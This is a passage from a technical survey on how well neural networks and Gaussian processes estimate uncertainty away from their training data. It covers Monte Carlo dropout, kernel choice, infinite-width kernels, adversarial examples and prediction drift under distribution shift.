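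In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani removed several stretches from a record of solar irradiance and fitted a ReLU network with five hidden layers to the rest. The network's interval widened over the missing stretches, but not enough, while the Gaussian process's interval was too wide. They state that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated because the Gaussian process it approximates isn't calibrated. They suggest ranking a new point's spread among the spreads at the training points instead of reading it as an interval.

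For a classification example, they trained a small image-recognition network on handwritten digits, with dropout before its last layer, and showed it 12 pictures of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five pictures 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. They ran each picture through the network 100 times. For the pictures labelled 5, the scores of the leading classes overlapped heavily, so the spread gave a useful warning. But for the last pictures, the scores for 7 were well above the others, so the network gave the wrong label with high confidence.

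### A gap in a curve and a hole in a field

A decade later, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, obtained a different result for ReLU networks. Their true function was

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²,

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. They left out all training data between −0.5 and 0.5. This gap contains a trough and a peak of the sine, so a straight line drawn across it would miss the sine part by up to 0.39, nearly eight times the smaller of their two noise levels, 0.05. The paper is inconsistent about the outer limits of the inputs, giving ±1.3 in one place and implying ±1 in another.

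The experiments compared three models, each fitted to 15, 50 and 150 points. The first was a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The second was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of tanh units, its posterior sampled with a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The third was a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

All three models predicted better with more points, even inside the gap. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the outermost points. The dropout network's interval had nearly the same width everywhere at all three sample sizes, and in some places it was narrower away from the data than among them. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened the dropout network's interval among the data, but the interval still did not bulge in the gap.

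The dropout and Bayesian networks used different units as well as different inference methods, so this comparison alone can't show which difference caused the contrast. But Foong and colleagues saw the same contrast when both networks used ReLU units.

The second test used a field over a plane, with a smooth background, a ring of bumps, and rapid ripples inside a central circle. Djupskås and colleagues sampled only outside the circle, so no model could have learned the ripples. They gave the Gaussian process 500 samples and a dropout network with two layers of 124 units 10,000 samples, so that the two would fit the sampled area about equally well. The Gaussian process's variance rose inside the circle. The dropout network's variance was the same there as elsewhere, although its errors there were large.

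Training from several random starts and pooling the predictions changed the uncertainty estimates, because the variance of a pooled prediction is the average variance within each network plus the variance of the networks' means. For example, suppose the variance within each network is 0.01 everywhere, and the means agree near the data but have a variance of 0.09 in the gap. The pooled standard deviation is then 0.10 near the data and 0.32 in the gap.

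Pooling produced an interval that widened in the gap and beyond the data. The pooled version trained without dropout came even closer to the Bayesian models, which suggests that most of the improvement came from disagreement between starts. Pooling also requires training the network several times, which Monte Carlo dropout was meant to avoid. Even the mean was unreliable from a single start. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156, on data rescaled to unit variance.

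### Why the two ReLU results differ

Differences between the studies in distance tested, network width, dropout rate and plot scale could explain why one ReLU network's interval widened beyond the data and the other's barely did. The variance formula for one hidden layer, p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ²φᵢ(x)², helps to separate their effects.

Three of the four change the size of the interval but not its shape. Spreading the same function over 1,024 units instead of 32 divides the standard deviation by √32, or 5.7, as with the copied units in the section on dropout. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.15, with the weights adjusted to keep the same mean, widens the interval by 26 per cent everywhere. The number of standard deviations plotted also multiplies the whole interval by a constant, but both studies used about two for their ReLU intervals.

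The standard deviation does change with distance. If the units' breakpoints are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with half the units facing each way and all output weights equal in size, the formula gives the following standard deviations, relative to the value at the edge of the data.

| x | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.23 | 2.6 | 8.7 |

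At 1.3, the interval is only 23 per cent wider than at the edge of the data, which is easy to miss on a plot, but at 10 it is nearly nine times as wide. The interval also grows far from the data in networks with more than one hidden layer, because each pattern of dropped units leaves a smaller ReLU network whose output eventually follows a straight line. The spread between patterns then grows in proportion to distance unless all the lines have the same slope. Both observations about extrapolation can therefore be correct, because Gal and Ghahramani's plot extends far from the data and the other study stays close to it.

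Distance from the training data can't explain why uncertainty grew in the gaps for the solar irradiance network but not for the networks of Djupskås and colleagues. A peak in uncertainty there needs at least two hidden layers, and five large layers have more capacity to produce one than two layers of 32 units, but neither study varied depth to test this.

The result may also depend on training details. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, a 2023 tutorial, repeats one toy problem with different dropout rates, numbers of training passes and architectures, and reports that the resulting uncertainty maps were highly inconsistent. One of its networks converged after about 500 passes over the data and showed no overfitting until 10,000, so a programmer could not tell from the usual training curves where to stop.

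In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) trained networks with no constant term in the last layer on 32,000 noise-free samples from several one-dimensional functions. The interval was widest where the function's value was largest, although the data were equally plentiful elsewhere. When the true function was a constant with noise added and the last layer did have a constant term, training set the network's weights to zero and stored the constant value in that term, so the spread vanished.

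Verdoja and Kyrki also corrected the formula for a network of K units that estimates a single average ȳ, which the section on dropout took from Osband and colleagues. The best weight is ȳ/(Kp − p + 1), which makes the mean 0.05 per cent too low when K = 500 and p = 0.8. For ȳ = 10, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050. Their trained networks had variances of 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. They attributed the excess to sampling noise, but that should be very small with the million samples they drew. A more likely cause is that training left the weights unequal, because unequal weights have a larger sum of squares than equal weights with the same mean.

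### Two clusters and two digits

In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) tested classification in the plane. They drew 200 points around (2, 2) for one class and 200 around (−2, −2) for the other. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel was uncertain everywhere far from the two clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. The dropout result did not change when they added units, up to 10,000, or layers, up to four.

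Whether the networks were wrong depends on what counts as the right answer. Both clusters came from Gaussians with the same variance, about 0.1 in each direction. Under those Gaussians, a point only 0.1 away from the line x = −y already belongs to its nearer class with a probability above 99 per cent. The networks' confidence at (10, 10) therefore agrees with the process that generated the data, unlike the Gaussian process's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues treat that uncertainty as correct because nobody who saw only the 400 points could know that the pattern continues.

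The same issue arises in land-cover mapping. A network may classify an unsampled region correctly, but its confidence there depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the training data.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models on handwritten zeros and ones and tested them on images t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, where x₁ is a one, x₀ is a zero, and t runs from −1 to 2. Between the two originals, all the methods were uncertain, most of all halfway. Beyond either original, only the Gaussian process was uncertain. It took as input 20 features from a network they had first trained to separate the two digits, rather than the pixels themselves.

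Dropout did give higher uncertainty for digits absent from training. Its average uncertainty, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes, was 0.04 for zeros and 0.02 for ones, against 0.33 for twos and between 0.43 and 0.50 for the digits from 3 to 9. Liu and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian process classifier's probabilities approach one half when the kernel assigns a test input almost no similarity to the training inputs. They add that this protection fails if the kernel overstates similarity.

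### Gaussian processes with the wrong kernel

The Gaussian process performed well as the reference in these experiments partly because the test functions suited its kernel. Over a longer range it can extrapolate badly, as it did on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record. Gal and Ghahramani remark that a suitable kernel would capture the record's seasonal cycle. Rasmussen and Williams had already built one from four parts, including a periodic part, and fitted it to the data up to 2003. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, compared its forecast with later measurements. Carbon dioxide passed 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above the model's predictions for that year. The model predicted the seasonal cycle correctly but underestimated the long-term rise.

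Stephenson and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to a kernel that alters a conclusion, which in a test on 24 artificial data points meant raising the predicted mean by 0.01. At x = 6.25, outside the data, the change needed was so slight that random functions drawn from the old and new kernels looked identical. At x = 2, among the data, the kernel had to change so much that functions drawn from the new one had visibly smaller peaks and troughs.

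They applied the same search to the carbon dioxide model and found a kernel whose prediction does reach 415 ppm in 2019, although its prior is very hard to distinguish from the original kernel's. Only the later measurements could show which kernel to prefer.

A kernel can also give too little variance inside a gap. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) argues that the Gaussian kernel, also called the squared-exponential kernel, does this because it allows only extremely smooth functions, so what the model learns in one place largely determines the function everywhere else.

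To calculate how strong the effect is, suppose that the length-scale and the prior variance are 1, and that we take m exact measurements very close together near x = 0. These determine the function's value and first m − 1 derivatives at x = 0. The remaining variance at distance r is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean r² is at least m. The table compares this variance at r = 2 with the variance under the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|), a rough member of the Matérn family, whose smoothness the modeller can choose.

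| Measurements crowded at x = 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared-exponential variance at x = 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| Exponential variance at x = 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With ten exact measurements, the squared-exponential model's prediction of an unobserved value has almost no uncertainty. This would be justified if the function were as smooth as the model implies, but few soil or climate variables are. Measurement noise makes the prediction less certain because it obscures the function's higher derivatives.

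*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) includes a test in which the true function was a quadratic in two inputs. Intervals from the squared-exponential family of kernels contained the true value only about 34 per cent of the time. A Matérn kernel smoother than the exponential kernel had larger errors, but its intervals contained the true value 74.5 per cent of the time, so choosing the kernel by accuracy would have given intervals with lower coverage.

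*Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Coker and Doshi-Velez, 2023) shows that kernel settings fitted to the data usually work best on data like the training data but can give poor predictions on other data. Learning the smoothness or allowing more extreme functions seemed to help, but using a kernel built on a neural network did not clearly help. The effect of a mismatch can persist even among the training data. Sollich derived that, with few input dimensions, the rate at which a Gaussian process learns depends on the mismatch between its kernel and the truth even with unlimited data.

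*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) fitted Gaussian processes to 2,000 points on one side of a phase transition, an abrupt change in a material's behaviour, and used them to predict values on the other side. Inside the training region, the predicted variance matched the squared error. Beyond the transition, it was about ten times too small on data from a model of magnetism and five times too small on measurements of electrons in a solid. If the errors were Gaussian, nominal 95 per cent intervals would then contain the truth 46 and 62 per cent of the time. The variance still rose and fell with the error, so it showed where the predictions failed but not how large the errors were. Gal and Ghahramani's suggestion of ranking the spreads would work for such a model, but not for a dropout network whose spread is nearly constant.

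Some of the evidence favours Gaussian processes. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) compares three models in a simulated example, and only the Gaussian process's uncertainty band contained the true function over the whole extrapolated range. A quadratic model's band also widened, but only because it always does so away from the average input, regardless of where the data end.

A Gaussian process predicts how its errors at several points should vary together, and Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, use this to test the kernel. One test computes eᵀC⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors at m held-out points and C is their predicted covariance. If the kernel is right, the result averages m. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, instead change the inference to aim directly at good predictive uncertainty, and report better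 calibration than a standard Gaussian process when the model is wrong. But the held-out test needs measurements from the region in question, so it can't be used in a map's unsampled regions.

### From one input to thousands

A failure on a simple curve is enough to refute a general claim, such as that the spread of dropout's predictions always grows away from the data, but it does not show how often a large model will fail in practice. Liu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with dropout, which was 89 per cent accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. It was less overconfident than the same network without dropout, but it still gave confident labels to many photographs from CIFAR-100, a separate collection. They could not have predicted how many from their two-dimensional example.

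Gaps in the data also become harder to avoid as the number of input dimensions grows. Fifty evenly spaced points cover an interval closely, but the same spacing in ten dimensions would take 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, points. Any realistic dataset with ten input dimensions therefore leaves gaps across most of the input space, and a model that raised its uncertainty in all of them would be uncertain almost everywhere. To avoid this, a model has to ignore most of the differences between inputs and respond to a few.

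The small experiments hardly test whether a network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, because they have only one input. With hundreds of predictors, a network may learn to ignore one that has no effect in the training regions but matters elsewhere.

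## Trained networks compared with Gaussian processes on the same data

The experiments in the last section mostly had one or two input variables. A network that classifies photographs has thousands, and most differences between photographs don't affect the label. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups compared such networks with their matching Gaussian processes on the same images. The images were small and the networks were tiny by 2026 standards, partly because the computation needed for exact Gaussian process prediction grows as the cube of the number of training examples. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the comparisons cover only familiar kinds of input.

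### Accuracy without convolution

Lee and colleagues derived the deep-network kernel in 2017, then compared trained networks with Gaussian processes on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Their networks were fully connected, with every unit receiving every output of the previous layer, so they had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours. Both methods used targets of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others. The researchers tuned the networks' learning rates and starting weights by automatic search, and used held-out images to choose the depth and prior variances of each Gaussian process. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ReLU units.

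| Training images | Trained network | Gaussian process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 digits | 92.52 | 92.79 |
| 10,000 digits | 97.71 | 97.65 |
| 50,000 digits | 98.64 | 98.75 |
| 1,000 photographs | 32.25 | 36.08 |
| 10,000 photographs | 45.45 | 47.80 |
| 45,000 photographs | 53.13 | 55.66 |

With 50,000 training digits, the Gaussian process classified 11 more images per 10,000 correctly than the networks did. On photographs, it was two to four percentage points more accurate at every training set size. The networks could adapt their hidden units to the task and the Gaussian process could not, but this brought no visible benefit. Wider networks came closer to the Gaussian process's accuracy. Among 180 networks with five hidden layers that fitted every training photograph, the widest consistently generalised best.

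The Gaussian process's error bars were also informative. When Lee and colleagues sorted the test images by predicted error and averaged the errors in groups of 100 images, the actual error rose closely with the predicted error. This result covers only test images similar to the training images. In the test by D'Angelo and Henning described earlier, the same kind of model was less uncertain about some pictures of clothing than about some digits.

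Neither method classified photographs well, however. The ResNet-18 in the previous section, which has convolutional layers, was 89 per cent accurate on the same ten classes.

### Accuracy with convolution

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network and two convolutional ones. The convolutional networks both had eight layers of 512 filters and differed only in how the filter outputs reached the last layer. The flattened version passes on the outputs from each position separately, while the pooled version averages them over all positions, so a pattern counts equally wherever it appears. Computing the kernel for the pooled version took about 1,200 hours of processor time because it requires a covariance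 for every pair of pixel positions in every pair of images.

The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, that Lee and colleagues obtained with each architecture's starting kernel and tangent kernel after adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

| Architecture | Starting kernel | Tangent kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 73.2 | 70.5 |
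| Convolutional, pooled | 84.8 | 83.7 |

The choice of architecture changed the kernels' accuracy by 22 points. The starting kernel did better in every row, which is surprising because it corresponds to training only a network's last layer.

Whether finite networks beat their kernels also depended on the architecture. The fully connected kernel beat single finite networks, even those trained with weight decay and a larger learning rate. Averaging many networks removed this difference, as the theory predicts. The flattened kernel beat the basic network but lost to one trained with weight decay and early stopping, which together added 10 to 15 points. The pooled network beat its kernel even in its basic form, though a preprocessing step that reduces the correlation between pixels brought the kernel to within one or two points. Ensembles of pooled networks were well ahead of the best kernels,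 so random initialization does not explain their advantage.

At infinite width, sharing filters across positions has no effect on the output of the flattened convolutional network. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues shifted and cropped the test images, and the accuracy of a wide flattened network fell as fast as that of a fully connected one. A narrow flattened network with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, and the pooled network was the most robust. A photograph and a copy shifted by a few pixels can therefore be similar inputs for a narrow network but not for its infinitely wide counterpart.

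They also trained the linear approximation of the pooled network, which very wide networks should follow. After more than 10 million steps, it fitted less than 90 per cent of the training images and was about 70 per cent accurate on new ones, worse than both the real network and the infinite-width kernel. For this architecture, a fixed-kernel model at realistic width describes training poorly.

### How often training finds the same answers

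Two methods with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the mistakes of trained networks and Gaussian processes. They used MNIST, with each digit labelled odd or even. From a million random starts, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 images until they made no training errors, then recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. They also drew a million sets of answers from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

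The 913 sets of answers that occurred in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of sets made up 90 per cent of each sample, and a given set's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.9 per cent for the networks and 1.6 per cent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues saw similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a network for film reviews.

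The tangent kernel matched the trained networks less well. About a third of the trained networks gave sets of answers that never appeared in ten million draws from the kernel. Mingard and colleagues suspect this is because the theory assumes extremely small training steps.

They conclude that networks generalise well mainly because random weights tend to produce good functions, and that gradient descent contributes only a smaller correction. Critics pointed out that the plots show considerable scatter and come without a statistical measure of fit, so they don't rule out a contribution from the optimiser. Supporters replied that a factor of ten is small when the probabilities of possible functions range over hundreds of orders of magnitude.

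The agreement is less striking than the number 10³⁰ suggests, though. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are roughly independent, so the probability of a set of answers is close to a product of 100 separate probabilities. Any two accurate methods that find the same few digits ambiguous will therefore agree on which sets are common. We also can't infer much about the function elsewhere from its answers on 100 ordinary digits, so two networks that count as identical in this experiment could disagree on every unfamiliar input.

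Part of the dispute was about what kind of simplicity random weights favour. If they favoured every rule with a short description, networks might continue patterns beyond their data. If they mainly favour smooth functions, networks will be better at filling gaps than at other predictions. The mathematical argument shows only that functions which random weights produce often must be simple, but some simple functions do not come up often. Copying a binary number digit by digit is a very simple rule, but a fully connected network that learns it from odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training data contain no examples of a final 0.

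### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The most serious objection to treating networks as Gaussian processes is that a fixed kernel cannot learn features, as discussed in the section on wide networks. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) raises this objection against infinitely wide Bayesian networks and notes that they perform considerably worse than the best ordinary networks. It also gives a small example in which a flexible finite network does better because the model's initial assumptions are wrong.

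Width makes this hard to test, because extra units let a network represent more functions while also bringing it closer to a fixed kernel. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) separates the two effects using deep Gaussian processes, the stacked processes from the argument about dropout. With suitable kernels, these can represent any function even when each layer has a single unit, so any effect of width must come from something other than capacity.

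A very wide deep Gaussian process provably turns into an ordinary one. Two-layer models fitted to noisy data with a sudden step at x = 0 illustrate this. At width 1, the first layer could stretch the input around the step, so the second layer only had to fit a gentle slope. The resulting kernel had short-range correlations at the step and long-range ones away from it. As width grew, the kernel came to depend only on the distance between inputs, with the same length-scale everywhere, and the model no longer fitted the step.

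On six regression datasets with at most 1,000 points, the best deep Gaussian processes had a width of 1 or 2, while Bayesian neural networks usually did best with 8 to 16 hidden units. Wider models did worse, but extra depth usually helped. When Pleiss and Cunningham kept the prior covariance the same, three-layer models gave the test data a higher probability than one-layer models on five of the six datasets.

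Ordinary trained networks showed a similar pattern, but only with enough weight decay. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at around 1,000 units per layer, and on CIFAR-10 residual networks did best at widths of roughly 500 to 1,000. With almost no weight decay, wider networks tended to do better, which may explain why the widest networks performed best in the 2017 experiments. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior on the weights, so the Bayesian argument applies only when the decay is strong enough to matter. Pleiss and Cunningham conclude that narrower networks have better built-in assumptions and that wide ones perform well despite their width. They add that width may still help in practice by making training easier.

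### Fitting a kernel to a network's behaviour

Researchers can also fit a Gaussian process to finite networks instead of deriving one from an infinite network. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, trained groups of networks that differed only in their random initialization, recorded their predictions on held-out inputs, and chose the kernel that gave those predictions the highest marginal likelihood. The fitted kernel describes the networks' behavior whether or not they are near the infinite-width limit.

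In one experiment, 20 ReLU networks with six hidden layers learned a sum of sine waves with ten frequencies. Early in training, the fitted kernel contained only low frequencies, and higher ones appeared later. So the same network acts like a Gaussian process whose length-scale shortens during training, and the stopping time partly determines which points count as near the training data.

Fitted kernels can also differ from the infinite-width theory, which predicts that every correlation of a ReLU network tends to 1 as depth grows. Li and colleagues examined untrained networks with 128 units per layer and found that the fitted correlation of very deep ReLU networks instead dropped sharply with distance, clearly so at 256 layers. The limit theorems don't cover these networks, which were deeper than they were wide, because the theorems fix the depth and let the width grow.

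They also used fitted kernels to predict generalisation. For each of 17 regression datasets, they fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on held-out inputs, with a separate length-scale for each input variable. If a network's predictions vary quickly with a variable that hardly matters in the data, the two sets of length-scales differ. Across datasets, networks whose length-scales matched those of the data more closely had a smaller gap between test and training error, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.86 depending on the type of network and training time.

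The harder test was to choose among 32 network designs for a single dataset. The relationship held on five of seven datasets. On one of the other two, networks with tanh units caused the failure, possibly because the kernel family suited them badly. All the held-out inputs came from random splits of each dataset, so the method has not been tested on predicting errors in regions without data.

### Digits outside the training set

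Guo and colleagues measured the tangent kernel on 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten per class, before and after training. Before training, the similarities were mixed across classes. Afterwards, similarity was high within each class and close to zero between classes, a change that cannot happen with a fixed kernel.

They then trained a network on only the digits 0 to 4 and plotted each image's tangent features, the gradients that make up the tangent kernel, as a point on a plane. The digits used in training formed five well-separated clusters. The digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together, and even the 7, which resembles a 1, had no cluster of its own. Balestriero and colleagues' experiment with the corners of a cube showed that plotting points on a plane can distort distances, so this is evidence about which classes separate, not about how far the new digits lie from the old ones.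 The result is also expected, since training did not reward the network for telling a 5 from an 8.

Another network was trained on all ten handwritten digits and then tested on printed ones. It did relatively well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the tangent features of printed and handwritten digits were more similar, though the test used only ten printed images of each digit. The tangent features of the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to those of every digit. A Gaussian process with this trained kernel would have a variance close to its prior value for such letters, while the network can only classify them as digits.

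Guo and colleagues trace such failures to directions in feature space that training never used. In a simple example, six ReLU units learn the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If one unit has its breakpoint at 2, it is off for every training input, so it has no effect on the training error and gradient descent never changes its weights. Beyond x = 2 the unit switches on, and its random starting weight changes the slope of the prediction, a problem that can't be detected from the training error.

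### Small changes that reverse an answer

The test images discussed so far had not been altered to cause mistakes. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for people to notice that nevertheless gets a different answer from the network. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs in 2014. They are the most direct evidence against the intuition that networks give similar answers for similar inputs, because the changed input is very close to one that the network classifies correctly, where the intuition should be most reliable.

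A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Changing each number by two of the 255 brightness steps moves the photograph by a distance of only 0.43. Two unrelated photographs that differ by 0.25 at a typical pixel are 13.9 apart, about 32 times as far. Suppose that a Gaussian process on raw pixels has a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 10 and prior variance 1, and that the original photograph is a noise-free training point. The variance at the changed photograph is then at most 0.002, so the error bar would be too small to serve as a warning.

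A network compares inputs in feature space, where distances can be very different from those in input space. Each layer stretches some differences between inputs and shrinks others. If eight layers each double a particular kind of difference, it grows 256-fold, and a change of 0.43 becomes one of about 110. That is much larger than the distance of 13.9 between unrelated photographs, if the layers leave that distance unchanged.

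Networks need this ability because the correct answer sometimes changes over a short distance. In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, one class filled a disc of radius 0.89 and the other lay on a circle of radius 1 around it. Two points on either side of the gap can be only 0.11 apart but need different labels, while opposite points on the circle are 2 apart and need the same label. The 100 nearest neighbours of a typical point by ordinary distance included both classes. Training separated the classes, so most of the nearest neighbours measured by the trained network's kernel had the same label as the point.

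An adversarial example arises where a network amplifies a difference that does not affect the true label. The training loss only measures errors on the training images, so it does not directly penalise sensitivity to changes absent from those images. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many adversarial changes alter faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. On that account, two photographs that look the same to a person can differ substantially in the evidence the network uses.

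Even in the infinite-width theory, small changes to the input can matter more than one would expect. If both kernels of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network are scaled to equal 1 at zero angle, two inputs of the same length separated by a small angle θ, in radians, are about θ apart in the starting kernel's feature space but about √(θ/π) apart in the tangent kernel's.

| Angle between inputs (radians) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
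| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, starting kernel | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Distance, tangent kernel | 0.20 | 0.057 | 0.0056 |

The difference comes from units that switch on or off between the two inputs. A share θ/π of the units that are on for one input is off for the other, and their gradients change abruptly however small the angle θ is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average prediction changes by at most the feature distance times a constant that depends on the training data. The average prediction can therefore change more steeply close to a training point under the tangent kernel than under the starting kernel, though it does not have to.

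Mingard and colleagues counted critical test images, those for which some input inside a small surrounding box gets a different answer. Functions with more critical images made more errors and had a lower probability under the Gaussian process posterior. So the posterior favours functions whose answers are stable close to the data, but it does not exclude functions with some critical images. The count also depends on the size of the box. Test accuracy barely measures this stability, because a random small change seldom lies along one of the few directions that a network stretches most. A network can classify 98 per cent of new digits correctly and still give wrong answers for inputs very close to many of them.

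## Tests where images and other inputs drift from the training data

The networks in the previous section classified either new images from the training collection or images altered to fool them. In practice, many inputs fall between these cases, such as a blurred photograph, readings from an aging sensor, or data from a ship sailing faster than in any recorded trial. Several groups have built benchmarks that gradually move test inputs away from the training data and record how the predictions and error bars change.

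### Predictions that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in networks with high-dimensional inputs, predictions moved towards a single value as the inputs became less familiar. That value was often close to the optimal constant solution, which is the fixed prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored. This differs from the large, confident errors that many researchers expect when networks extrapolate.

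The constant depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the class frequencies in the training data, so ten equally common classes each get a probability of 10 per cent. For a network that predicts both a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training labels.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and product reviews, with convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models). Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its average score is 0.5 if it cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. As this score rose, the network's predictions moved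 closer to the constant on average, under all three loss functions. The predicted variance also rose with the shift, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

The product reviews give weaker support than the other datasets. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to make less confident predictions on examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant. The results are also averages over whole test sets, so they could include a minority of confident errors.

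The drift in the network's predictions resembles the behaviour of a Gaussian process, whose mean returns to its prior value far from the data. If the modeller sets the prior mean to the average label, both models end up predicting that average. But a network trained on squared error gives no error bar to show that it has done so.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. After training, the matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the training examples lie mostly along them. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so it comes out of the multiplication smaller than a familiar one, and the gap widens with each layer. If each of five layers leaves an unfamiliar input 60 per cent as large relative to a familiar one as it was before, it ends up about 8 per cent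 as large. The biases then determine most of the output.

They checked these steps on networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the later layers, the signal shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, and a smaller share of it lay along the main directions. When they set the signal near the end of the digit and CIFAR-10 networks to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

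Their proofs cover the simpler case of deep ReLU networks that separate two classes and have no biases except possibly at the output. Training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction, so an input whose representation has little component along that direction in any one layer produces a small output. The output bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It therefore matches the constant only if those examples have the same class balance as the whole training set.

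Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. When a network that estimates age from faces was given blurry pictures, its predictions drifted toward the constant, as expected. They did not when the pictures contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to read uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input that contains a feature the network relies on can still move the prediction far from the constant.

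### Using the drift to make cautious decisions

If predictions fall back on a known constant, a designer can try to make that constant lead to a safe decision. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining always earns 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages will abstain.

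On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the shift grew. A standard classifier, whose training never rewards abstaining, almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the gap between them widened with the shift. The reward network stayed fairly close to a reference method that had used the shifted data to set its threshold.

The method depends on the class balance. With these rewards, if one class makes up more than 80 per cent of the training data, always naming that class beats abstaining, and the drift would lead the network to name it for unfamiliar inputs. At 90 per cent, for example, always naming it earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. A land-cover dataset that is mostly forest could easily pass the 80 per cent threshold.

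### Why some networks drift and others grow

These results seem to conflict with the proof that a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line along any ray. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two by claiming divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They say Kang's networks behave differently because a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits the signals between layers, and little except the biases contributes to the output when a high-dimensional input is far from the training data.

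I find two of these reasons weak. Bounded probabilities do not have to drift towards the class frequencies, because in the theorem of Hein and colleagues they approach 1 for a single class. Normalisation does not seem necessary either. Kang and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their analysis of the layers on digits and CIFAR-10 with no normalisation, layer normalisation and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using a batch of examples.

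Input dimension and the kind of shift explain more. The straight-line theorem covers inputs whose length grows without limit in a fixed direction. Blurring an image, rotating it or replacing it with a sketch changes its direction in pixel space but keeps its pixel values bounded. Kang's proofs also assume inputs of length at most 1.

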